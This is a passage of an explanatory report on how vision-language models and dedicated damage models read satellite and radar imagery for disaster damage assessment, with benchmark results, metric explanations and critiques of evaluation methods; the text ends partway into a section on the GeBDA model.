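# Vision-language models reading disaster, satellite and field imagery for humanitarian response

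## Background: how damage is read from images

Building damage assessment determines which buildings a disaster has damaged and how badly. The most reliable method is for an engineer to walk through each building, but in the first days after an earthquake or cyclone, engineers are few and many places are out of reach. Humanitarian organizations therefore begin with satellite images of whole cities, drone images of single neighbourhoods, and photographs that residents and aid workers take with their phones. Trained analysts have long examined these images by eye.

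Two kinds of AI system now help read damage from images. A dedicated damage model only finds or grades damage, and it outputs a map or a score for each building, not text. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text, so a user can ask it in ordinary words whether a bridge is still standing. The damage maps that aid agencies used in 2026 came mostly from human analysts and dedicated damage models, while VLMs were used mostly in research, trials and assistants.

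### From satellite to field team

In March 2025, earthquakes of magnitude 7.7 and 6.7 struck central Myanmar. Within hours OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, contacted the United Nations Satellite Centre (UNOSAT), which analyses satellite images for UN agencies for free. UNOSAT says it triggered the International Charter Space and Major Disasters, an arrangement for obtaining satellite images quickly after a disaster, and coordinated the mapping with more than eight other bodies.

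Once the images arrive, mapping teams usually locate buildings by laying footprints, which are building outlines from a map, over the picture. Many footprints come from OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers maintain. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, warn that these outlines can be missing or out of date, especially where towns are growing fast. A method that attaches damage estimates to footprints will miss any building that has none.

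Analysts then grade each building and publish the results. In Myanmar, UNOSAT's analysts marked 28,672 buildings and structures as visibly damaged. They put the results on a web map, and OCHA also sent them out as PDFs because connections in the field kept failing.

OCHA then chose 700 of more than 2,000 candidate locations for its assessment teams to visit, weighing the damage map together with security, logistics and population density. It ranked places with visible destruction and poor access first, and places with little visible damage last. A badly hit town whose damage did not show from above would have ranked lower as a result. As a check, field teams uploaded over 1,000 geolocated photographs through a phone app, but UNOSAT does not report how often the photographs contradicted the map.

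The European Union's Copernicus Emergency Management Service mapped the same disaster. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre is responsible for the service and hires companies and universities to do part of the work, according to its *Manual for CEMS-Rapid Mapping Products* (2020). Copernicus started about three hours after the earthquake, analysed 57 areas and estimated that 17,843 buildings were affected, according to *Conclusion of Copernicus EMS Activation*, a notice from MIMU, an information service for aid agencies in Myanmar. That total covers only those 57 areas, so it is not an alternative to UNOSAT's figure.

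Volunteers make maps too. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Building damage assessment* page advises organizers to hand out squares about 150 metres a side, which one person can finish in about 15 minutes. More recently, volunteers have also checked AI damage predictions. After the June 2026 earthquakes in Venezuela, 600 people spent four days doing this in an app called MapSwipe, according to the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's *Role of GeoAI in Damage Assessment for Disaster Response*. The team learned that several volunteers can make the same mistake, split votes are hard to resolve, and remote checking is incomplete until someone adds field data.

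### Optical images, radar images and before-and-after pairs

Optical satellites in effect take photographs. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images about every five days, with pixels 10 metres across. The sharpest commercial satellite images have pixels about 0.3 metres across. A house 10 metres square fills one pixel in a Sentinel-2 image but more than a thousand in the commercial image. These satellites cannot photograph the ground through cloud or in darkness. Drones take images with pixels of a few centimetres and can photograph walls from the side, but batteries, weather and flight permits limit how much ground they cover.

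Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echo, so they work at night and through cloud. But their images are grainy and geometrically distorted, and few people can interpret them without training. One common technique measures how similar the echoes are between two passes. To make a damage proxy map after an earthquake, analysts measure this similarity for one pair of images taken before it and a second pair that straddles it. Where the similarity is much lower in the second pair, something on the ground has probably changed, and in a built-up area the change may be damage.

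*The 2023 COPERNICUS Emergency Management Service On-Demand Mapping Earthquake Workshop* (Ceccato, Pekel and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from Indonesia in November 2022. Cloud and haze obscured the optical images, and the media reported damage that was missing from the first maps. The analysts then identified a new area from a damage proxy map. The technique needs satellite passes with the same viewing geometry, preferably close together in time, and does not show how severe the damage is.

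Most methods, human and automatic, work from two images of the same place, one taken before the disaster and one after. The earlier image helps to tell a collapsed house from one that was never finished. But it can also mislead, because a house built between the two dates looks like a change, and a different camera angle makes tall buildings appear shifted sideways. In many developing regions, no usable earlier image exists. Cioppa and colleagues conclude that operational systems should rely mainly on the image from after the event and use an earlier image when one is available.

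### How experts grade damage by eye

Organizations that make emergency maps have agreed on a common damage scale through the International Working Group on Satellite-based Emergency Mapping (IWG-SEM). Its *Building Damage Assessment Chapter* (2018) has four classes, which Copernicus has used since October 2017. An analyst marks a building as "destroyed" when more than half of it has collapsed, or when any part has come down to the ground floor. "Damaged" covers everything from a partly fallen roof to lost chimneys and tiles. "Possibly damaged" is for doubtful cases, such as a building in deep shadow or one with traces of rubble beside it. All other buildings get the label "no visible damage", though the group stresses that they may still have structural damage.

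The scale is coarse because analysts often put buildings in the wrong class when they tried to separate several degrees of damage, especially the lighter ones. The group found this by comparing assessments made from satellite, aircraft and drone images. Its guide allows a split between minor and major damage only with pixels of about 0.1 metres, which usually requires images from aircraft or drones.

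Some damage does not show in images at any resolution. In a pancake collapse, the floors drop onto one another and the roof lands on top, apparently whole. Ceccato and colleagues report other examples from the 2023 workshop, where Copernicus staff, contractors and civil protection agencies reviewed their earthquake maps. After the Beirut explosion, satellite images did not show the broken windows and façades outside the port area. In Zagreb, a roof looked extensively damaged in drone pictures but different in a satellite image from three days later, because people had cleared the debris and made repairs.

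The participants considered it well known that satellite maps undercount earthquake damage, and one question for discussion was whether to multiply the counts by a correction factor. They also complained about delays. Recent deliveries had come 44 to 92 hours late, and in Afghanistan, where local building materials made damage hard to see, analysts waited several days for images sharp enough to use.

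### The xBD dataset

AI systems learn to recognise damage from images that people have labelled. The most widely used collection, *xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019), contains before-and-after pairs of commercial satellite images from 19 disasters, including earthquakes, floods, hurricanes, wildfires and tsunamis. Annotators outlined each building on the earlier image, laid the outlines over the later one and gave each building one of four damage grades.

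| Damage grade | What the annotator looks for | Buildings | Share of graded buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | No trace of water, burning or structural harm | 313,033 | 76% |
| Minor | Partly burnt, cracked or missing bits of roof; water around the building | 36,860 | 9% |
| Major | Part of a wall or the roof has fallen in; water or mud around the building | 29,904 | 7% |
| Destroyed | Burnt out, collapsed, under water or mud, or gone | 31,560 | 8% |

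Another 14,011 buildings have no grade. Graded and ungraded buildings total 425,368, half of the 850,736 annotations that Gupta and colleagues report for xBD, evidently because they count each building once in each image of its pair.

Water around a building can mean minor or major damage in xBD, and the definitions barely separate the two. In floods, according to *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026), the surroundings are part of the label, so a model can grade a building correctly from the water while learning little about the building itself. xBD's scale also corresponds poorly to the experts' scale. Tables comparing the two match xBD's "minor damage", which describes severity, with "possibly damaged", which describes doubt. For such reasons, many researchers merge the three damaged grades into one.

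Specialists from the California Air National Guard, NASA and the US emergency agency FEMA reviewed a random sample of the labels, also by looking at images, and corrected the 2–3% they found wrong. A high score on xBD therefore means that a model agrees with people who looked at the same pictures. It does not measure agreement with field truth, the damage that inspectors record on site. Gupta and colleagues say that their scale is not an authoritative damage rating.

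### How the two kinds of model work

*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a typical VLM as having an image encoder, a projector and a large language model. The encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers. In the common design described in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), the encoder first cuts the image into small squares, such as 16 by 16 pixels, and makes one vector from each. Further layers then adjust each vector using all the others, so the vector for a patch of grey rubble also contains some information about the street around it.

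The projector converts these vectors into visual tokens, which have the same form that the language model uses for pieces of words. Some models also compress the image at this step. In Qwen3-VL, a family of openly available models, the projector merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The language model receives the visual tokens together with the user's prompt and produces its answer one token at a time, computing each token from everything before it.

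Dietrich, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *GeBDA*, gave a VLM square pieces of xBD images, each 512 pixels wide, and the encoder turned each piece into 256 visual tokens. At about half a metre per pixel, each token covers around 16 by 16 metres of ground, roughly the plot of a detached house. A token can hold detail smaller than this, but the language model can mention a few missing roof tiles only if the encoder preserves them when it compresses the image. This is one reason for cutting satellite scenes into small pieces first.

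Dedicated damage models have a more rigid design. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response*, by Dietrich, Alfredsson and colleagues, describes the winning entry in the competition for which Gupta and colleagues made xBD. The entry first located the buildings and then classified their damage, using a network that passes both images of a pair through the same encoder. Models of this type assign a class to every pixel, and ordinary software can then combine the pixels inside each building's footprint into one damage grade.

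A dedicated model cannot explain why it graded a house as destroyed or answer a question about a nearby bridge. But its output covers every pixel, so it does not have to write out a list of buildings. When a VLM has to list hundreds of buildings as text, its coordinates can drift and it can include buildings that do not exist. A dedicated model also commonly produces a score for each building, and the user chooses the cut-off above which a building counts as damaged. A lower cut-off finds more of the damage but raises more false alarms.

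### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a model grades 10,000 buildings, of which 1,000 are truly damaged. It flags 800 of these and misses 200, so its recall, the share of damaged buildings it flags, is 80%. Of the 9,000 undamaged buildings, it wrongly flags 450 and leaves 8,550 unflagged, so its specificity, the share of undamaged buildings it leaves unflagged, is 95%.

A field team that receives the map sees 1,250 flagged buildings, but only 800 of them are damaged. Precision, the share of flagged buildings that are damaged, is therefore 64%. Although the first two figures sounded good, more than one visit in three would be to an undamaged building.

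Researchers like to sum up a model in one number. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is 0.71. F1 treats a missed building and a false alarm as equally bad, though a rescue team may not. Accuracy, the share of all buildings the model gets right, is 93.5% here, but a model that never flagged any building would score 90%.

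Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. The model flags 12.5% of the buildings, and 10% are damaged. Flagging the same number at random would still classify 80% of buildings correctly, mostly because most buildings are undamaged. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (93.5 − 80) ÷ (100 − 80), or about 0.68. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa is also useful for comparing two damage maps when nobody knows which is right.

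Precision depends on how common damage is. If *d* is the share of buildings that are damaged, then

precision = recall × *d* ÷ (recall × *d* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *d*))

The table keeps the same model, with 80% recall and 95% specificity, and changes only the disaster.

| Damaged, of 10,000 buildings | Found | Wrongly flagged | Precision | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 (about the share in xBD) | 1,920 | 380 | 83% | 0.82 | 0.76 |
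| 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 500 | 400 | 475 | 46% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% | 0.24 | 0.22 |

At the edge of a disaster zone, where one building in a hundred is damaged, six of every seven buildings the model flags as damaged are undamaged. Damage is much more common in the xBD benchmark. Gupta and colleagues chose areas that contained damage, and about 24% of the graded buildings are damaged. An organization that runs the same model over a whole province should expect lower precision than the benchmark suggests, even if the model works just as well there.

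All these figures also depend on who decided which buildings were damaged. Suppose the 1,000 damaged buildings are those an expert labeled from overhead images, and another 500 have wrecked interiors under sound roofs. If the model finds 800 of the 1,000 and none of the 500, its recall is still 80% against the expert's labels, but 53% against all 1,500 damaged buildings.

### What was in use in late 2026

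Cioppa and colleagues report that Copernicus maps were still largely the work of experts who interpret images by eye. In a June slide deck, the Copernicus Emergency Management Service (2026) described its AI work on building damage after earthquakes and storms as "investigating the potential".

Three dedicated damage systems have been used operationally, including DISHA and HASTE. UNOSAT has worked with DISHA, a tool that runs Google's damage models, since late 2025 and has used it in 11 activations in nine countries, according to UN Global Pulse, the UN innovation lab that leads the project. Microsoft's HASTE and its forerunners have supported responses to 31 disasters since 2023, according to *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026).

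The third system, ABDA, belongs to the World Food Programme (WFP) and compares free Sentinel-1 radar images from before and after a disaster. WFP (2026) reports that after a magnitude 7.4 earthquake in Colombia in August 2026, ABDA assessed 2.1 million buildings in under five hours for less than 20 dollars. WFP's project page gives speed and cost but not error rates, which are what users most need to know with radar at this resolution. In the city of Pereira, the system classed 8,918 of 81,266 buildings as damaged. If its specificity were 95%, as in the example above, roughly 3,700 of those buildings would be wrongly flagged.

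VLMs had not reached this stage. Dietrich, Sapkota and colleagues call their damage-mapping VLM a preliminary implementation. Robinson and colleagues list vision-language assessment as a future direction for HASTE and say it is an open question whether such models are reliable on fine-grained damage.

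## General vision-language models tested on satellite images

Most VLMs are general models, built to answer questions about any image. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure how well these models read satellite images. Some, such as GEOBench-VLM, cover geospatial tasks in general, while FloodNet, from 2021, covers a single hurricane. Two newer ones, DisasterM3 and DisasterInsight, cover damage across many disasters. As with xBD, their answer keys come from images and maps, not from field truth.

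### DisasterM3

For *DisasterM3*, Wang, Xuan and colleagues (2025) collected 26,988 satellite images of 36 disasters on five continents, including earthquakes, wildfires, explosions and one armed conflict. Of these, 22,214 are optical and 4,774 are radar. The team wrote 123,010 instruction pairs, each a question or task with a reference answer, and kept 30,042 for testing.

Experts answered the questions about the type of disaster, the land use and the kinds of object damaged, and GPT-4o varied the wording. For counting questions, annotators outlined each building and marked it as intact, damaged or destroyed, and software counted the outlines. For spatial questions, experts drew boxes around two objects and described where one was relative to the other, and GPT-4o supplied the wrong answer options. Experts also drafted descriptions of the damage and advice on recovery, which GPT-4o polished.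 Three teams checked one another's work.

One sample question from Wang and colleagues asks how many buildings were totally destroyed and offers five options: 11, 15, 18, 21 and 25. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The right answer is 18, and the others are roughly 20% or 40% above or below it, so a typical wrong answer, such as 21, is a near miss. The scene also contains 21 intact buildings, so a model that confused intact buildings with destroyed ones could choose 21.

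The table gives accuracy in percent on optical before-and-after pairs, for the largest tested version of each model and without any training on DisasterM3.

| Model | Released | Disaster type | Land use | Damaged objects | Building count | Road area | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 79.6 | 52.4 | 7.2 | 25.5 | 25.0 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 80.5 | 49.4 | 10.6 | 24.2 | 21.4 | 49.8 |
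| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | January 2025 | 74.8 | 47.0 | 6.8 | 34.8 | 28.9 | 50.8 |
| InternVL3-78B | April 2025 | 72.5 | 43.5 | 5.3 | 29.4 | 28.7 | 56.1 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Think | April 2025 | 51.6 | 27.0 | 7.4 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 24.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | August 2024 | 53.5 | 16.3 | 3.7 | 26.4 | 24.2 | 22.7 |
| EarthDial-4B | December 2024 | 58.1 | 10.6 | 3.2 | 30.2 | 20.8 | 14.5 |
| TEOChat-7B | October 2024 | 64.9 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 22.5 | 23.3 | 18.2 |
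| Guessing | | 20 | | | 20 | 20 | 20 |

GPT-4.1 named the disaster correctly four times in five, but its counting was only slightly better than guessing. The scores for damaged objects look worst, partly because the question has several right answers and a model apparently gets credit only for the complete set. EarthDial and TEOChat were trained specifically on satellite and aerial images, but this did not help them much. Two older models, LLaVA-1.5 (October 2023) and GeoChat (November 2023), have scores for only two of the six tasks, and neither beat guessing on spatial relations. Wang and colleagues also list Claude 3 (March 2024) among the models they tested, but their results tables have no score for it.

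When the models had to give their own building counts instead of choosing from a set of answers, GPT-4.1's root mean square error was 116 buildings and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's was 54. This measure gives large errors more weight, so a few crowded scenes can account for most of it.

Accuracy also depended on the kind of disaster. Across all question types, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 51% of questions about landslides, 27% about earthquakes and 22% about armed conflict. Wang and colleagues explain that landslides often happen on rural slopes with few objects in view, while earthquakes and explosions mostly hit built-up areas. The models were therefore weakest in built-up areas, where an aid agency would most want a count.

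Wang and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between disasters in the United States and elsewhere (41.8% and 42.8% for GPT-4.1), and they take this as a sign of little geographic bias. But "elsewhere" groups Japan and Portugal with Haiti and Rwanda, so the comparison cannot show whether accuracy falls in the places with the least training data.

### DisasterInsight

A damaged hospital needs a different response from a damaged house, but xBD does not record what each building is used for. *DisasterInsight* (Tehrani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added this information from OpenStreetMap. It matched buildings if the OpenStreetMap outline covered at least 10% of the xBD footprint or, failing that, if the centre of the nearest mapped building was within 10 metres. About half the buildings had a match, but many of the matching entries did not include the building's function. After filtering,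 only 14% of buildings had a known function, in one of eight categories such as residential, medical or educational. The labels come from the map at the time of download, so a building may have had a different use when the disaster struck.

The latest version has 134,108 records covering 15 task types. Some concern one building, some concern several marked buildings, and others require counts or a report on the whole scene. Most answers follow directly from the xBD and OpenStreetMap labels. For the reports, a language model, Llama 3.3-70B, wrote the reference text from a summary of the labels without seeing the image. One summary describes a flood scene with 51 buildings, of which 18 were affected and four destroyed, but gives the function of only three buildings.

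The researchers tested five models on 3,171 questions and task prompts, then fine-tuned two of the models (trained them further) on examples from the benchmark. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Released | Damage grade | Change over time | Function, accuracy | Function, macro-F1 | Spatial relation | Response priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | October 2025 | 64.2 | 22.7 | 91.0 | 30.1 | 39.8 | 31.0 |
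| Qwen3-VL-8B | October 2025 | 72.7 | 44.1 | 86.6 | 25.9 | 53.4 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 81.2 | 44.8 | 74.9 | 21.0 | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | August 2024 | 77.1 | 61.5 | 85.6 | 24.0 | 34.6 | 33.3 |
| TEOChat | October 2024 | 80.1 | 31.8 | 84.6 | 23.7 | 33.8 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | | 88.9 | 89.5 | 93.3 | 37.0 | 70.7 | 38.1 |
| TEOChat, fine-tuned | | 90.0 | 90.6 | 93.3 | 24.0 | 65.4 | 28.6 |

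Most labelled buildings are homes, so a model that nearly always answers "residential" gets high accuracy for building function. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each category with equal weight, so clinics and fire stations count as much as houses. The fine-tuned TEOChat has an accuracy of 93% but a macro-F1 of 24%.

The damage grades need similar caution because about 76% of the graded buildings in xBD are undamaged. If the test questions have the same mix, a model that always answered "no damage" would beat both untuned Qwen3-VL models and come close to the other three. Qwen3-VL-30B, the larger of the two newest models, graded damage worst.

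Every score for response priority is a multiple of 1/42, which suggests that this task had only about 42 questions. If so, Qwen3-VL-8B's rise from 31% to 38% after fine-tuning means it answered three more questions correctly.

### Why some tasks are harder

Tehrani and colleagues conclude that VLMs handle visible damage better than building function, comparisons, counts or reports. For the untuned models, the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because a model that always answered "no damage" would score well. After fine-tuning, the gap between visible damage and the other tasks is clear.

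This is partly because some answers need more evidence than others. A single cue, such as brown water across a field, can be enough to name a disaster. To count destroyed buildings, a model has to find every building and judge whether it is destroyed. Where few buildings are destroyed, even a low rate of false alarms can double the count.

Crowding makes this worse. A visual token can cover about 16 metres of ground, as in the previous section's example, so parts of several houses in a dense settlement may share one token. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered counting questions less accurately as the number of buildings in the scene rose. InternVL3, however, did best in the emptiest and the most crowded scenes, so density alone does not explain the differences in accuracy.

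Building function is also hard to identify, because the roof often does not show it. A small clinic and a house can look the same from above, and a model has few labelled clinics to learn from. Tehrani and colleagues found that scores were higher for categories with more examples. Homes were recognised well, but rare categories were often confused with common ones. The rare categories include the medical and emergency buildings that responders need to find first.

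A model is more likely to make an error when it compares several buildings. If it grades one building correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it will grade all four buildings in a set correctly only 41% of the time. It must also know what the buildings are used for to rank them by priority.

Any statement in a generated report can be wrong. Wang and colleagues describe a flood scene for which GeoChat reported agricultural damage although the image showed no farmland. They also scored the models' recovery advice from 0 to 5. GPT-4.1 averaged 3.94 for recognising whether an area needed recovery work, but 2.93 for setting the right priorities and 2.56 for covering the essential measures. GPT-4.1 judged all the models, including itself. Similarly, in *RAPID* (2026), which used newer models and combined satellite and street-level images, human reviewers rated the reports well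 on factual consistency and lowest on whether the recommended actions were feasible.

### What fine-tuning gained

Fine-tuning on DisasterM3 raised InternVL3-8B's average accuracy from 31.3% to 41.7%, close to GPT-4.1's 42.3%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 31.2% to 40.4%. Most of the gain was in recognition. For example, InternVL3-8B's accuracy in identifying the type of disaster rose from 54% to 79%.

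Counting scores hardly changed, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rising by 0.1 points and InternVL3-8B's falling by 1.2. When InternVL3-8B had to give its own number, its error rose from 87 buildings to 109. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the model learned patterns particular to its training examples. It improved in scenes with fewer than 50 buildings and got worse in scenes with 50 or more.

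Counting did improve on DisasterInsight, where Qwen3-VL-8B's average error on the total number of buildings fell from 176 to 25. Some of this may come from learning how many buildings an xBD scene usually contains, which would help less on images cropped to a different size. The model also gained 16 points on damage grades and 45 on recognising change over time, but only 11 in macro-F1 on building function.

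Fine-tuning seemed to improve the written reports most. In DisasterM3, the average mark for Qwen2.5-VL-7B's damage descriptions rose from 1.75 to 3.90 out of 5. In DisasterInsight, Qwen3-VL-8B's score for word sequences shared with the reference report rose from 3 to 20 out of 100. A fine-tuned model learns the format and vocabulary of the reference reports as well as their content, and both scores can reward it for style. Tehrani and colleagues acknowledge that text similarity does not fully capture whether a report is true, and they treat the task as a diagnostic rather than a test of an operational system.

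Neither paper gives separate scores for held-out events, so the gains could be smaller in a new disaster.

### How radar images changed the scores

Wang and colleagues repeated their test, replacing the post-disaster optical image with a radar image. They left out the land-use task, so the table averages the other five tasks for both kinds of image.

| Model | Optical, average | Radar, average | Building count, optical | Building count, radar |
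|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.3 | 35.2 | 25.5 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 32.1 | 24.2 | 20.6 |
| InternVL3-78B | 38.4 | 31.8 | 29.4 | 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 39.2 | 22.8 | 34.8 | 14.6 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best model at counting buildings in optical images, scored worse than guessing on radar images. It did no better than the version with 7 billion parameters, which averaged 22.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor radar results to the scarcity of radar images in the models' training data and to the smaller amount of information in radar images. Fine-tuning recovered part of the loss, raising InternVL3-8B from 21.5% to 34.1%.

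The answer key may make the models look worse at reading radar images than they are. Where experts could not interpret a radar image, they took the answer from an optical image of the same place, so some questions may ask about damage that no one could see in the radar image. The radar test is also smaller, with 976 images against 5,024 optical ones. One score rose on radar images instead of falling, with GPT-4.1 going from 7% to 18% at naming damaged objects.

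Tehrani and colleagues added free Sentinel-1 radar images to some whole-scene tasks and report no evidence that these solved the problems they had found. Agents, which are systems that let a model call software tools, have also had trouble with radar. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), a review of agents for crisis response, reports that none of eight models correctly answered more than 6% of the 50 radar questions in the ThinkGeo benchmark. GPT-4o selected the right tool with 78% accuracy but still got almost all of the answers wrong.

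For an aid agency this matters most after cyclones and floods, when radar may be the only image available.

### Two models from 2026

The models in both benchmark papers date from October 2023 to October 2025. The best evidence on later models comes from *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on DisasterM3 images. Both models came out in 2026, though neither was its maker's strongest public model at the end of that year.

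The researchers asked the VLMs for counts, using up to 1,927 optical before-and-after image pairs from 15 disasters. They compared the VLMs with their own system, SIREN, which is closer to a dedicated damage model. SIREN finds buildings and roads in the earlier image, uses small trained classifiers to judge whether each is damaged, residential or blocked, and counts the results with ordinary code. The researchers also fine-tuned several image models to predict counts directly. Of these, SatlasPretrain did best on damaged buildings.

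The table shows the average error per image pair. A program that always answers zero has an error equal to the true count, so its row also gives the average number of objects in a scene.

| Method | Damaged buildings | Destroyed buildings | Blocked road segments | Destroyed homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 9.31 | 3.27 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5.97 | 3.00 | 0.87 | 1.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.74 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
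| SatlasPretrain, fine-tuned | 3.15 | 1.31 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| SIREN | 2.90 | 1.13 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Claude Opus 5.5's counts of damaged buildings were off by 4.7 on average, in scenes that averaged 9.3. This is much better than always answering zero. Claude also beat the fine-tuned SatlasPretrain on blocked roads and destroyed homes, where GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than always answering zero. Averaged over eight kinds of question, Claude's error was 32% lower than that of always answering zero and SIREN's was 54% lower, while GPT's was 60% higher.

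The comparison favours SIREN and SatlasPretrain, because they were trained on other images from the same 15 disasters, while the VLMs were tested zero-shot. Gupta, Huang and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol at its low reasoning setting. They chose that setting after a trial on 60 scenes per question, in which the high setting did slightly better on damaged buildings and worse on destroyed ones. They tried three prompt styles, but only with Claude. Better prompts might narrow the gap somewhat.

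These errors show that counting was still a weakness in 2026, but they cannot be compared with the older DisasterM3 scores because the test images and the measure are different. The VLMs were also slow. The researchers estimated that answering eight questions about an area of 100 square kilometres would take Claude about an hour and a half, GPT four hours and SIREN under two minutes.

Gupta, Huang and colleagues then compared SIREN with independent damage records from three US disasters that were not in its training data. They did not include the VLMs in that test, although including them would have been more informative for a humanitarian user than another comparison with image labels.

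VLMs still struggle with disaster tasks when given software tools. According to *Trust Before Autonomy*, GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 22% on the disaster tasks in the OpenEarthAgent benchmark, slightly below GPT-4o, but 52% on urban planning. On DORA, a benchmark of 515 tasks from 45 disasters, the six best agents all scored between 51% and 54%.

### Several models as a jury

In *From Pixels to Semantics*, Shakya, Hoier and Ahmed (2026) propose a "VLM-as-a-Jury", which uses several VLMs rather than relying on one. They sharpened xBD images of a tornado and a hurricane with AI, detected the buildings, cropped each one and asked four VLMs to grade its damage and explain the grade. The VLMs were two versions of Gemma 3 (March 2025) and two of Qwen3-VL (October 2025). Four jurors then marked each answer from 0 to 100, and the average mark determined each model's rank.

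The jurors rate how good another model's answer looks rather than vote on whether a building is destroyed, so the method ranks models but does not grade damage. Three of the four jurors were also among the models being assessed, and the fourth was Ministral 3 (December 2025).

For the tornado in Moore, Oklahoma, Shakya and colleagues also compared the grades with xBD's labels, after merging the four grades into two groups, light and severe. The table shows the resulting accuracy alongside the jury marks and CLIPScores for the cut-out buildings.

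| Model | Accuracy against xBD labels | Jury mark | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 87.1% | 88.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.8% | 88.6 | 58.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.4% | 76.0 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.1% | 75.7 | 56.6 |

The jury ranked the models in roughly the right order, but it scored Qwen 12 to 13 points higher when accuracy differed by at most two points. It may have rewarded clearer or longer explanations, since its instructions included completeness and clarity. A user who saw only the scores would think the Qwen models were much safer than the other family.

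The accuracy figures would not hold in a typical disaster area. Qwen3-VL-32B's precision of 82% and recall of 93% imply that nearly half the test buildings had severe damage, compared with about 15% in xBD as a whole. At that share, with the same recall and specificity, precision would drop to about 47%.

Real voting on damage grades could still help, but only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models each grade 85% of buildings correctly. A majority vote is right 94% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 85% of the time if they all fail on the same buildings, and in that case their agreement gives false confidence.

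Shakya and colleagues do not measure how often their models misjudge the same buildings, but there are reasons to expect that this is common. All four models came from only two families and were given the same sharpened images. All four also raised roughly three false alarms for every severely damaged building they missed. A simple check would be to count the buildings that two models both get wrong. If the errors of Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 3 12B were independent, both would be wrong on about 2% of buildings. A much higher figure would mean that a vote adds little. Until someone does this check, agreement between VLMs is weak evidence that a building is damaged.

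### Whether CLIPScore measures correctness

xBD has damage grades but no written descriptions, so Shakya and colleagues had no reference text to compare with the models' explanations. They used CLIPScore, which needs none. It relies on CLIP, a model that turns an image and a piece of text into two vectors. The score is based on the cosine of the angle between them:

CLIPScore = *w* × max(cos(image vector, text vector), 0)

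Here *w* is a constant that scales the score, which Shakya and colleagues report as a percentage. A high score means that the text and image are similar by CLIP's measure, not that the damage grade is right. A description that mentions a house, a roof, debris and a street could score well even if it calls an intact roof collapsed. CLIP also accepts only 77 tokens at a time, so the researchers split longer explanations into pieces and averaged the scores, which can hide a wrong grade in one piece.

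In the table above, the four models rank in the same order by CLIPScore as by accuracy. This is mildly encouraging, but four models on one tornado are too few to establish a link, and a ranking of models does not show whether a particular description is true. A more direct test would be to take correct descriptions, change only the grade from "no damage" to "destroyed", and check whether the score falls.

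Poor image quality is a further problem. *Efficient Few-Shot Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) warns that CLIPScore may reflect visual quality more than content in degraded images. The building cut-outs in the jury study were often degraded, and "blurry" was among the prominent words in the models' descriptions of lightly damaged buildings. *DamageArbiter* (2026), a study of street-level images, describes the reliability of CLIP-based damage assessment as underexplored.

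This also weakens the case for sharpening the images. Shakya and colleagues report that sharpening raised Qwen3-VL-8B's CLIPScore by about two points, while Gemma 3 12B's score rose one point on the tornado images and fell slightly on the hurricane images. They did not compare damage grades with and without sharpening, so it is unknown whether sharpening made any model more accurate.

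## GeBDA: a vision-language model that writes a damage map as text

The VLMs in the previous section answered questions about a scene or graded buildings that other software had cut out. In August 2026, Dietrich, Sapkota and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Google tested whether a VLM could produce the whole damage map by itself. Their model, GeBDA, is a fine-tuned version of Gemma 4, a family of openly available VLMs from Google DeepMind. It takes a before-and-after image pair and a short prompt, and writes a list of all the buildings with a location and damage grade for each. To the researchers' knowledge, no earlier VLM for satellite images had both located and graded buildings in one pass.

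### How a building becomes text

The researchers replaced each building's outline with a bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains it. They then laid a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells over the image. Four numbers give the top, left, bottom and right edges of the box, and a fifth gives the damage grade, from 0 for no damage to 3 for destroyed. An invented list of three buildings, with round brackets in place of GeBDA's square ones, would look like this:

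(112,640,158,701,0)(120,718,171,770,3)(598,240,660,322,1)

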